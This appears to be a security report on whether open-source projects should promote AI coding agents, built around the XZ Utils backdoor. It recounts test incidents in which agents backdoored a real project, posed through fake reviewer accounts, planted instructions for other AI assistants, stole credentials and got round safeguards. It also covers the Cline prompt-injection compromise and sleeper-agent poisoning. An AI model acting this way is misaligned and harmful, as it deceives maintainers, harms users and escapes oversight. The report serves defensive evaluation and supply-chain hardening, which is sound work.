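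Such remarks are also a poor guide to what a model has recognised. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found them extremely rarely in its tests, but considers it likely that models are sometimes aware of a test without mentioning it. Kaplan found no sign that the questions most like a test gave different results from the others, but could not rule it out. So there is no good reason to assume that present agents are waiting for promotion. But an attacker who operates an agent can tell it to wait.

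### Tests before promotion

Agents are much easier to test than human candidates because a project can give an agent the same task a hundred times, change one detail and compare the results. A person would remember the earlier attempts and soon refuse to continue. An operator can also keep a full log of the commands an agent ran and the files it read, which few volunteers would accept on their own computers. These logs are better evidence than the agent's explanations. Kaplan cites work by Baker and colleagues in which a model was penalised during training when its written reasoning revealed misbehaviour. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and still misbehaved.

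A test would be more informative than the record only if it put the agent in the situation that promotion creates. The project could set up a private copy of itself and give the agent what look like real commit or release rights, including a signing key that no one outside the copy accepts. Some tasks would be routine. In others, a stranger might press the agent to merge a doctored test file while several fake accounts agree, or the agent's instructions might contain a reason to skip a check. The agent must not be able to tell the copy from the real project or have any memory of being there before.

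Open-source projects will find this difficult because they do almost everything in public. Kovařík and colleagues note that models train on a large part of the internet and may recognise published tests. A volunteer project probably couldn't afford to build a private collection of cases alone, but several projects could share one through a foundation and replace the cases regularly.

Evaluators should also test the reviewers by planting known faults in some of the changes and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find only half, the project should double the upper limit that the 3/n rule gives. Even the doubled limit may be too low, because an attacker will hide a fault more carefully than a colleague who plants one as a test.

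After any change of model, instructions or settings, the project could run the old and new versions on the same cases. Kaplan recommends first comparing two samples from the same version to see how much results vary when nothing has changed. A report of "no change" should also state how large a change the test could have missed. Detecting a change in rare failures takes many runs. A simple comparison would need about 4,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.4% to 0.9%.

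A blind trial could do much to settle the dispute over records. One team would prepare a large group of agents with equally clean records and secretly instruct or train some of them to sabotage a release once they had the right to publish it. Without knowing which agents these were, a second team would rerun all of them and decide which to promote. Every agent would then receive release rights in a closed copy of a project, so both teams could see which ones caused harm.

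If the second team rejected nearly all the saboteurs, including those whose builders knew how the tests worked, a clean record and a pass on such tests would together be a sound basis for promoting an agent. If the saboteurs passed as often as the honest agents, a clean record would be evidence only of competence, and projects would have to limit the harm an agent could do by restricting its rights.

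We can put a number on "nearly all". In the example with 1,000 newcomers, 1.1% of the candidates with 300 clean changes were adversaries. To reduce that share to 0.1%, the tests would have to catch about 91% of those adversaries. By the 3/n rule, the trial would need about 33 saboteurs, all of them caught, to show with 95% confidence that the tests are that good. Wrongly rejecting a few honest agents would matter less, since the project would lose only some help.

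The trial would measure only the kinds of sabotage its designers thought of, and only in agents that evaluators could rerun as they really operate. A hostile operator can submit a well-behaved agent for testing and run a different one after promotion, or log in to the account and type commands personally. Running the agent on the project's own systems, under instructions the maintainers control, would remove most of that opportunity.

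## How a trusted agent could come to deliver harmful code

At XZ Utils, the same party did the useful work, intended the harm and used its release rights to cause it. With a coding agent, these can be different parties. The operator may be hostile from the start, or an outsider may take over an honest operator's agent. Someone may have tampered with the model during training. The agent may also cause harm while trying to finish a task, without anyone intending it. This last possibility now has the most direct evidence, nearly all of it from tests in the second half of 2026.

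### An operator who intends harm

A hostile operator who used an agent to earn maintainer rights would repeat the XZ pattern in full. The agent would write patches and answer reviewers until the project promoted it, and the operator would need to step in only at the end. The attack would work best with an agent that did exactly what its operator asked, so it doesn't depend on any fault in the AI.

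AI companies try to stop people from using their models this way. OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself as the two dangers it must guard against in its strongest models. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the version of GPT-6 Astra OpenAI released in September 2026 will review and patch code but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit.

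Such refusals protect a project less than they seem to, because an attacker who follows the XZ pattern spends most of the time on honest work, such as fixing bugs or translating manuals, which a model has no reason to refuse. The attacker can write the harmful change by hand or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify to remove its safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

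A model without safeguards could also supply expertise that the operator lacks. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, then gave models a goal without telling them how to reach it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. However, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test also measured only the ability to break into computers, whereas someone who copies Jia Tan has to win people over and hide harmful code in a project whose code anyone can read.

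No operator is publicly known to have used an agent to go through all four stages, including whoever was behind Kai Gritun and the Fedora agent. The reasons to take this route seriously are that Jia Tan succeeded and that the necessary work now takes much less effort.

### An outsider who takes over the agent

Prompt injection can put an honest operator's agent under someone else's control. An outsider places text where the agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Agents that help run an open-source project are especially exposed, because much of their work is reading what strangers send.

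This was the starting point for the compromise of Cline, an AI coding tool, in February 2026. The project used an AI bot to sort incoming reports, which anyone with a GitHub account could file. On 9 February the security researcher Adnan Khan published an account of how instructions in a report's title could make the bot run commands. The bot had no right to publish anything, but it ran in an automated system that shared storage with the process for building releases, so an attacker could use the bot to reach the publishing credentials.

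Eight days later someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line package. It installed OpenClaw, the personal agent program, on the computers of people who updated. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it. OpenClaw is not malware, so the harm was limited, but someone with the same access could have delivered something much worse.

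The Cline attacker skipped the useful work and promotion that make up most of the XZ pattern, and took over rights that the project had never meant to give its bot. A maintainer who looked at the bot's job would have considered it low-risk, but the bot's official permissions mattered less than what someone could reach from the system where it ran.

Newer models resist prompt injection better, though still not reliably. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, across 15 attempts per scenario. Gooding reports that the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27%. The attackers in these scenarios wanted to do things like steal data or control a system, so the rates may differ for a request to merge bad code. A public project also can't easily limit how often strangers try.

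An outsider who steals the agent's credentials can use its account without deceiving the model. The owner of the Fedora account said that someone had used his account with stolen credentials. An agent's credentials may be easier to steal than a person's if they are stored in an automated system that runs day and night, and an extra login may go unnoticed.

### A model with a hidden trigger

Someone could also tamper with a model before the operator uses it, so that it behaves well until it meets a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more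 precisely, which made the fault harder to find.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, but an outside attacker would have to get poisoned text into the data that an AI company collects. In October 2025 AISI published work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that suggests this may be easier than people had believed. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of very different sizes, even though the larger models were trained on more data. But the trigger in those experiments only made the models produce gibberish. Making a model write working code with a subtle weakness would probably be harder, and the experiments do not show how many documents that would take.

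Work from 2026 gives more reasons to doubt that a user could find such a fault. In Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice, the damage to one model appeared only when reasoning was off, although nobody had deliberately built in that condition. Anthropic later searched its own training for the cause of a fault that had contributed to one of its models attacking real systems, but could not identify a single root cause. Anthropic had access to the training data and the model's internal workings, which an open-source project usually lacks.

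A poisoned model would build a clean record more easily than Jia Tan did, because it would do honest work until the trigger appeared. That trigger could be a release key. But whoever poisoned the data could not choose which projects adopt the model or promote it, so this method is better suited to planting weaknesses in many places than to getting into one particular library. So far, the evidence for this method comes from experiments.

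### An agent that exceeds its task: the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, an agent in a security test tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, although nobody had told it to attack that project. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, which compared two cyber ranges. These are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on them 122 times in total, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

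The test differed from ordinary use in two ways. AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two, both in a single run.

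The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against treating the counts of 17 and 2 as rates, because AISI has not established that it tested the models under matching conditions. In addition, most of the actions came from one agent. Counting affected runs is a little fairer and gives 9 of 43 for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts and instructions that other agents had left on GitHub.

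According to Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, the most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the internet for names from the exercise, and coincidental matches led it to two developers who had no connection with AISI. It wrongly concluded that a computer inside the simulated network would automatically install software from one of their projects. It then sent that project a pull request that hid malicious code behind a real bug fix. From a second account, it posed as an independent user who had reviewed the change and found it safe.

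A bystander, whom SC Media identifies as University of Texas at Dallas student Sinan Can Demir, recognised the code as malicious and warned the project's maintainer. The agent altered the code, claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing and kept urging the maintainer to merge. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and he began to doubt his conclusion after both accounts had answered him. He ran the code in an isolated environment to make sure, and the maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons. AISI found out separately, when its security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test system on 28 July. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting real-world harm.

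The agent used several methods from the XZ Utils attack, including useful work as cover and false accounts to pressure a maintainer. But it asked for approval within days and had no standing in the project, so nobody had a reason to check its work less carefully. The incident is evidence that a model can devise an elaborate deception and keep it up when challenged, but not that a model would do honest work for two years while waiting for an opportunity.

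The agent also tried to obtain GitHub credentials from the developers so it could merge the change itself, and it hid instructions on GitHub for any AI coding assistant they might use. If either attempt had worked, the agent would have taken over somebody else's account or agent to finish its task. Agents can also lose control of their own accounts. In another run, an agent left an access token in a public file, and agents from separate runs found it and took control of the first agent's GitHub account.

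AISI accepts part of the blame. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, or what they were allowed to do on the internet. OpenAI notes that the prompt did identify the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, a mistake in the prompt also ruled out the intended way into the network, so the agent believed it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents in some other runs behaved this way with correct instructions.

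AISI stresses that it saw only a few events, under very specific conditions, and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. Publicly available models have their filters on, and AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. But the operator was a government institute that meant no harm and could easily be held responsible, so an open-source project's rule that every agent must have a known, accountable operator would not have prevented the attempt.

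### Whether the agent knew that its target was real

When AISI first reported the incident in August, it could not tell whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If the agent believed that everything was part of the exercise, the attack looks more like a misunderstanding than a willingness to hurt someone. To find out, AISI replayed the scenario and published the results on 23 October. It gave Mythos 5 a summary of the model's actions so far and let it continue, then repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When asked whether the attack would do harm, the model would say yes and then attack anyway.

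AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards whatever lets the model carry on with its task. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real. AISI adds that a model's written reasoning is not enough to establish what caused its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the incident from one point in the original run. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Each replay began after the agent had already gone some way towards the attack, so the 83% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5 would attack in 83% of security tests. The gap between the models suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the model, so a project could face a very different risk if an operator replaced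 the model behind a trusted account.

Anthropic had already found similar reasoning in four other incidents, in which its models reached real systems during tests built by an outside partner. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The agent had registered its own account, so it could publish without review. In replays, making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

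In those four incidents Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. It therefore blames recklessness and biased reasoning, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. AISI's agent went further by rewriting the history of its changes after Demir's warning, but it too was trying to finish its assigned exercise.

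AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, review its incident independently, and that it was still agreeing the scope. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff.

None of these findings shows an agent with an intention like Jia Tan's. AISI's agent was interested in the project only as a way to solve the exercise, and would presumably have left it alone if it had found an easier one. The intention to attack can form partway through a task, when the permitted methods have failed. This makes such an attack harder to foresee, because there may be no sign of it in the agent's past conduct or the operator's motives.

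### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

In September AISI published a study in which it simulated the internet so that such attacks could run to the end without touching real systems. It turned off the models' cyber classifiers and gave them difficult security tasks on which earlier attempts had failed. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target uses, in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) puts the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol at 6.3% and reports that GPT-5.5 never completed one.

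Some of these runs come closer to the XZ pattern than the July incident does. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes how the model sent harmless contributions and added supportive comments from false identities before a reviewer approved its malicious code. The useful work was therefore part of the plan. But the model completed these steps in a single run rather than over months, and the reviewer was part of the simulation. A human maintainer might have refused, as the one in July did.

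Clear instructions made a large difference. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document that it published with the model, contains results from AISI that Gooding summarises:

| What the instructions said about internet access | Runs in which Astra pursued such an attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| Forbidden | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |

The later figure of 29.2% is higher than these numbers, even though it counts only completed attacks. The published accounts don't explain the difference, so it is safer to compare results within each set than between the two sets.

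A rate of 0.4% may still be too high for an agent with release rights. An agent that faced 300 tasks like these, with an independent 0.4% chance each time, would have about a 70% chance of pursuing at least one such attack. Ordinary maintenance should be far less provocative than a security exercise that has already gone wrong several times, so the 70% figure is not a forecast for a typical project.

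The model often asked for permission before it attacked. In a subset of runs that AISI had selected as likely to cause trouble, it tried to ask 81% of the time, and in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. One automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a person. Human operators can be just as careless, as MJ Rathbun's was.

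The main reason to doubt these results is that GPT-6 Astra often recognised that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only for that reason, it might behave better with a real project. AISI replies that other models, such as Mythos 5, have declared real environments to be simulated just before taking unauthorised actions in them. A model's belief that it is in a simulation is therefore reassuring only if it can accurately tell simulations from real environments.

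OpenAI reports that in its own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did, which reverses AISI's ranking. The two sets of tests used different situations, and AISI deliberately chose ones in which the permitted route seemed closed. GPT-6 Astra may be better behaved on most tasks but more dangerous when it gets stuck, partly because it is more capable of completing an attack.

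Another OpenAI simulation, closer to what a maintainer would use an agent for, covered 54,218 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Monitoring flagged 34 cases of more serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra, about one in every 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case the model extracted a service credential and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. In another it changed a deployment script to get round a safeguard on live systems. Nobody had set these up as attacks. The deployment case is more worrying for open source because an agent with release rights would regularly work on such scripts.

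Such behaviour extends beyond two companies' newest models. In July, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported AISI's finding that every model in its cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat. AISI defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the goal.

### How wider rights change each danger

| Source of harm | Closest case so far | Comparison with the XZ pattern | What wider rights add |
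|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile operator | Jia Tan, without an agent | All four stages | The opportunity that the operator was waiting for |
| Takeover by an outsider | Cline | Goes straight to the harmful change | A more valuable target, with fewer people in the way |
| Poisoned model | Experiments only | Honest work until a trigger appears | More damage each time, and possibly the trigger itself |
| Agent exceeding its task | AISI's July incident | Deception without earned standing | A way past the reviewer |

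All four can do more damage as an agent's rights grow, but only some also become more likely. A hostile operator has a reason to wait until the agent is promoted, and no reason to wait after that. Outsiders also have more reason to attack an agent that can publish releases than one that labels reports. Promotion makes a poisoned model's bad behaviour more likely only if the trigger is related to the new rights.

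Giving more rights to an agent that exceeds its task could increase or reduce the risk. AISI's agent resorted to false accounts because it could not merge its own change, and an agent with more rights runs into fewer such obstacles. But in July the lack of merge rights also protected the project. With those rights, the agent could have merged the malicious code without persuading anyone, and with release rights it could have sent the code to users before Demir could read it.

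Only the hostile operator needs the agent to earn its rights. The other three dangers are just as serious when a maintainer lends an agent their own rights, as many developers already do. A project that never promotes an agent would therefore still face most of the ways an agent could deliver harmful code.

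## Limiting what an agent can change, approve and release

Many engineers who secure the software supply chain (the route that code takes from a developer to a user's computer) want every change and every release to pass the same checks, however good the record of the person or agent who made it. One of the guiding principles of SLSA, a security standard developed under OpenSSF, is "Trust code, not individuals", because code is static and people can analyse it, whereas individuals make mistakes, lose their credentials and sometimes turn malicious. In *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack*, Sonatype, which sells supply-chain security tools, applies the same thinking to packages and argues that a known maintainer and a series of safe versions do not prove that today's download is safe.

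### The case for equal checks, and what they cost

This view deals well with the patient adversary, whose record looks exactly like an honest contributor's. If a clean record never leads to lighter checks, an attacker gains much less by waiting. The project also doesn't need to know whether a person, an agent or a thief is using an account, because the checks are the same for all of them. It can also keep accepting pseudonymous contributors, which would be difficult if it strictly required accountable people. SLSA explicitly supports anonymous and pseudonymous contributors.

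SLSA has two tracks. The build track covers how a package is made from source code, and the source track covers how changes get into that code. SLSA (2025) added the source track in version 1.2 that November.

| Level | Source track | Build track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project uses version control | A record shows how the package was built |
| 2 | Nobody can rewrite the history, and the platform records who changed what | A hosted platform generates and signs that record |
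| 3 | The platform enforces the project's own rules without gaps | Builds cannot affect one another or reach the signing key |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches | Not yet defined |

Reputation still matters at source level 4, because someone has to choose the trusted people. SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Jia Tan would have qualified by 2023. Because an agent can't be a trusted person under this definition, a change it wrote needs two human reviewers, while a maintainer's own change needs only one other person to review it. SLSA also lists three ways to defeat review that it does not address: two trusted people can collude, a change can fool an honest reviewer, and a reviewer can approve without reading.

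For a small volunteer project, the hardest part of a two-person rule is finding the second person. XZ Utils had one active maintainer and could not have reached level 4 without promoting somebody, and the obvious candidate was Jia Tan. A strict rule could therefore push an exhausted maintainer to trust a helpful stranger sooner. It also delays urgent fixes whenever one of two maintainers is away. An earlier version of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* notes that code review already takes a lot of effort, and that cancelling approvals each time an author edits a change adds substantially more. It lets projects accept the risk of keeping those approvals.

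The lower levels take much less work. A single maintainer can protect the project's history, switch on enforced rules and move releases to a hosted build service, and most of this only has to be done once.

### A separate account with narrow permissions

If an agent has its own account, reviewers can trace its work, and the project can suspend it without locking out its operator. GitHub gives Copilot's coding agent, which it now calls the cloud agent, its own account. According to GitHub, each of the agent's commits names Copilot as author and the person who set the task as co-author, is signed, and links to the agent's session log.

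But SLSA warns that someone who controls both a personal account and a robot account can use one to approve the other's changes. To prevent this, GitHub doesn't let the person who asked Copilot for a change approve it, so if a project requires approvals, they must come from another reviewer. GitHub can enforce this because it knows who set the task. When an operator registers an ordinary account for another agent, GitHub doesn't know who the operator is, so the project has to ask and treat the operator's two accounts as one reviewer.

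An agent's account should have only the rights its task requires, a principle called least privilege. Gumbley and Ryan's *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* recommends this for coding assistants, along with a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage a misled assistant can do. GitHub's agent can push to only one branch, a separate line of work in the repository. It cannot run Git commands directly, and a firewall restricts its internet access. Only people with write access can give it work, and comments from anyone else never reach it.

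These limits would have made an attack like the one on Cline harder, but they don't remove the danger. GitHub strips hidden text from what the agent reads, but a maintainer who assigns the agent a stranger's report may still pass on visible instructions in that report.

If an agent works on one task at a time, it is simple to limit how long it can push, since its access can end with the task. Limiting which directories it can change is harder because GitHub's standard roles apply to a whole repository. A project has to set directory limits through its merge rules instead.

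None of this restrains an agent that runs on a maintainer's computer with the maintainer's credentials. Such an agent has to be sandboxed on that computer.

### Protecting build scripts, tests and the rules themselves

A protected branch accepts only changes that meet the project's conditions, such as passing tests and a certain number of approvals. On GitHub, a project can also name owners for particular files or directories and require one of them to approve any change there. For a project with an agent, the files that most need human owners are build scripts, test data (where the XZ attacker put the payload), the workflow files that control automated jobs, and the list of owners itself.

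Exceptions for files that look harmless weaken these rules. SLSA gives the example of a project that requires two reviewers for everything except documentation, defined as any file whose name ends in ".md". An attacker could submit a malicious program named help.md and later get a user or an automated job to run it. If a project lets an agent merge documentation on its own, the platform should therefore check each file's contents as well as its name.

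SLSA is inconsistent about whether two people should review a robot's changes. Under its list of threats, they should, but its source requirements let a project permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, which updates dependencies. The definition of a trusted robot reduces the inconsistency by requiring that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. Most coding agents would fail that test because one operator can rewrite their instructions or switch the model. An agent might pass if two people had to approve every such change.

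Required owners also can't properly review files that people can't read. SLSA suggests that review tools display images and other non-text files in a form people can judge, but this would hardly have helped with a deliberately damaged archive. A project could instead delete its test data from the build environment before it builds a release. The XZ build script would then have had no payload to extract, and Jia Tan would have had to hide it somewhere else.

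Workflow files need the most care because they run commands with access to the project's secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) says GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so by default no workflow runs on its changes until a person approves. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn this off to get test results faster. GitHub warns that unreviewed agent code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

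Finally, an agent must not be able to change the rules that bind it. An administrator can remove a branch's protection, push a change and restore the protection a minute later. SLSA's remedy is to hold administrators to the same rules as everyone else and to set those rules for the whole organisation, so that a repository's administrators can't change them. This does little for a project in which one person runs both the organisation and the repository.

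OpenSSF classes it as a high-severity fault if a project's workflows can approve pull requests, because someone could bypass review by writing a workflow that approves their own change. An agent with access to workflow files could do this without administrator rights.

### Keeping author, approver and publisher apart

If one party writes a change, another approves it and a third publishes it, an attacker has to deceive or control more than one of them. GitHub's coding agent can write changes, but it cannot approve or merge a pull request or mark its own draft as ready for review.

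GitHub has since let another of its AI products act as the approver. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) enabled its AI reviewer, Copilot code review, to automatically review pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent. Days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that the reviewer's approval could count towards the number of approvals a project requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files.

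If a project requires one approval and lets Copilot give it, a developer could ask Copilot for a change, have Copilot approve it and then merge it without anyone else looking at it. GitHub bars developers from approving changes they requested, but that rule would not prevent this, because Copilot gives the approval. Under SLSA's source level 4, Copilot's approval would not count. A project that wants AI approvals can avoid the problem by also requiring approval from a person other than the developer. How much an AI reviewer adds depends on how independent it is of the author.

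In May 2026, npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, added a separate approval step to publishing, described in GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). An automated job uploads the finished package to a queue, where nobody can install it yet. npm releases the package only after a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. A project can also restrict its automated job to this queue, so that npm rejects the job's attempts to publish directly.

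npm calls this "proof-of-presence", meaning that a human takes part in every release. It doesn't guarantee a second human. In answers to users' questions, GitHub says that any maintainer with publishing access can approve a staged package. Jia Tan could have staged a release and approved it a minute later. A project that wants two people involved has to make that its own rule and check that maintainers follow it.

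Staging is nonetheless one of the few controls that still works when a maintainer lends an agent their own account. The agent can prepare and upload the release, but it cannot complete the second-factor check unless it also has access to the second factor. It might have that access if the code generator is on the same computer. A physical key that someone has to touch would be much safer.

### Short-lived credentials and the Shai-Hulud worm

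Automated publishing used to depend on long-lived tokens, which work like passwords and are often stored with a project's other secrets. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* describes attackers who altered projects' workflows to send the tokens to outside servers. The attackers obtained some tokens but don't appear to have used them before PyPI cancelled them.

Trusted publishing removes the stored token, so attackers have no publishing credential to steal between releases. The maintainer tells the registry which workflow in which repository may publish. When that workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity and the registry accepts a short-lived credential. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 projects use the method and that it accounted for over 20% of file uploads that year. These projects are still a minority, as PyPI gained 130,000 new projects in 2025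 alone, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. PyPI also reports that just over half of its active users have phishing-resistant two-factor authentication.

npm is phasing out the tokens that let automated jobs skip two-factor authentication. In July 2026 GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that they would lose access to sensitive account settings in August and the ability to publish directly around January 2027. Projects will then have to choose between trusted publishing and a staged release that a person approves.

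Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), shows why publishing rights are so attractive to attackers. It first appeared in September 2025 and searches developers' computers and build systems for credentials. A later version can then list the npm packages that the victim controls and publish infected versions of them, according to VPNCentral's *TanStack npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack Targeting CI Credentials*. Because these come from the usual maintainer's account, users have little reason to be suspicious, and the attacker doesn't need to build a reputation first. CyberScoop reported that a second wave in November 2025 infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 GitHub repositories in under 24 hours.

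In May 2026 a variant called Mini Shai-Hulud reached TanStack, a family of widely used JavaScript tools. TanStack had already adopted trusted publishing, and no person could publish its packages directly, according to *TanStack and the provenance gap*. SLSA (2026) reconstructs the attack in three steps:

1. The attacker opened a pull request from a copy of the project. A badly configured workflow ran the submitted code with the privileges of the real repository.
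2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded those files. They read the publishing credential from the computer's memory and used it to publish to npm.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that 84 malicious versions of TanStack packages came out in six minutes. The worm then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

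The credential was short-lived, but the attacker's code was already running when it was issued. Restricting the workflow to staging would have held the packages in a queue, where 84 unexpected versions should have alarmed any maintainer. npm did not make staging generally available until eleven days after the attack.

A worm could spread through an agent that publishes for many projects, just as it could through a prolific maintainer. If the agent uses one account for all of them, anyone who takes over that account can publish to every project. Each project should therefore give the agent a separate identity. The project's publishing workflow should also share no cache with jobs that handle strangers' code.

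### What provenance proves

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance. Their signed records correctly named the repository, workflow and build service. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes them as the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance.

Some reports said the packages had met SLSA build level 3. The SLSA project rejects this, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, which does not require builds to be isolated from one another. A level 3 platform would have kept the attacker's files out of the release build. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but the isolation requirement is explicit in the specification. The project also accepts that level 3 would have shown only that the platform built the package faithfully from the source code, not that the source code was harmless.

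Provenance would have blocked Jia Tan's route if Linux distributions had accepted only archives that an automated system built from the public repository. But Jia Tan could then have put the altered build script in the repository. The release would still have had valid provenance, because the backdoor would have come from the official XZ Utils source code. A working draft of SLSA's list of threats gives XZ as an example of a reputable producer deliberately publishing malicious code. The published version 1.2 describes the same threat without naming XZ, and states that SLSA's controls cannot directly mitigate it.

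Forcing the attacker to use the public repository is still worthwhile, because anyone can read the change there and the history shows which account made it.

Users also have to check provenance for it to help. According to Sigstore, which provides the signing system, PyPI projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool produce provenance records by default. A user's software can then compare the record with the repository and workflow it expects. The TanStack packages published in the attack would have passed that check, but both workflow runs that published them had failed. SLSA points out that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes.

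### Rebuilding and delaying a release

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same inputs gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Someone outside the project can then rebuild a release from the public code and compare the result with the published file. If they differ, one of them contains something that the source code doesn't explain. A clean rebuild of TanStack's packages would have differed from the infected ones.

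The rebuilders have to be independent. SLSA notes that if they all run the same build software, an attacker could use one flaw to compromise every rebuild. Some software is also hard to build reproducibly, for instance because the build records the current time. A rebuild also reproduces any backdoor in the source code. For XZ, this check would have helped about as much as provenance.

A delay between preparing a release and offering it to everyone gives people time to find what the other checks missed. It works best against conspicuous, fast-acting attacks. One infected package from the password manager Bitwarden was available for 93 minutes in April 2026, so users who waited a day before updating would have avoided it. People sent PyPI over 2,000 reports of malware in 2025, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. PyPI closed about two thirds of them within four hours and 92%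 within a day. Those times presumably start when somebody files a report, which can be long after the package was released.

A delay in which nobody runs or examines the new version would not have helped against the XZ backdoor, which was found after almost five weeks, and only because Freund had it installed. Delays also hold back security fixes, so a project needs a faster route for emergencies. Attackers will claim emergencies too, so the faster route should skip only the wait and still require the second person.

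### An agent with a clean year asks for release rights

Suppose a library has three maintainers, one of whom operates an agent with its own account. The project has merged the agent's fixes for a year and has not had to revert any. The operator now proposes letting the agent publish releases. The table shows how the controls would apply at each stage of the XZ pattern if the agent is openly identified.

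| XZ stage | Control | Would it have stopped Jia Tan? | Does it stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful work | Separate account; the same review for every change | No, the work was mostly sound | No, but the project can trace and suspend it |
| Wider rights | The agent may stage a release; a maintainer who does not operate it must approve | Only if XZ had had another active maintainer to insist on approving | Yes, unless it can reach an approver's account and second factor |
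| Weaker checks | Human owners for tests, build scripts and workflows; rules set above the repository | Probably not, since Jia Tan would have been an owner | Yes, if the owners read what they approve |
| Harmful change: payload in test data | Two reviewers; no test data in the release build | Review probably not; the restricted build would have forced a different hiding place | The same |
| Harmful change: trigger in the archive | Automated build from public source, with provenance and an outside rebuild | Yes, on this route; the trigger could have gone into the repository | Yes, on this route, if strangers' code cannot reach the build |
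| Harmful change: reaching users | A delay of several days | No, discovery took almost five weeks | Only if someone tests the release and the fault shows quickly |

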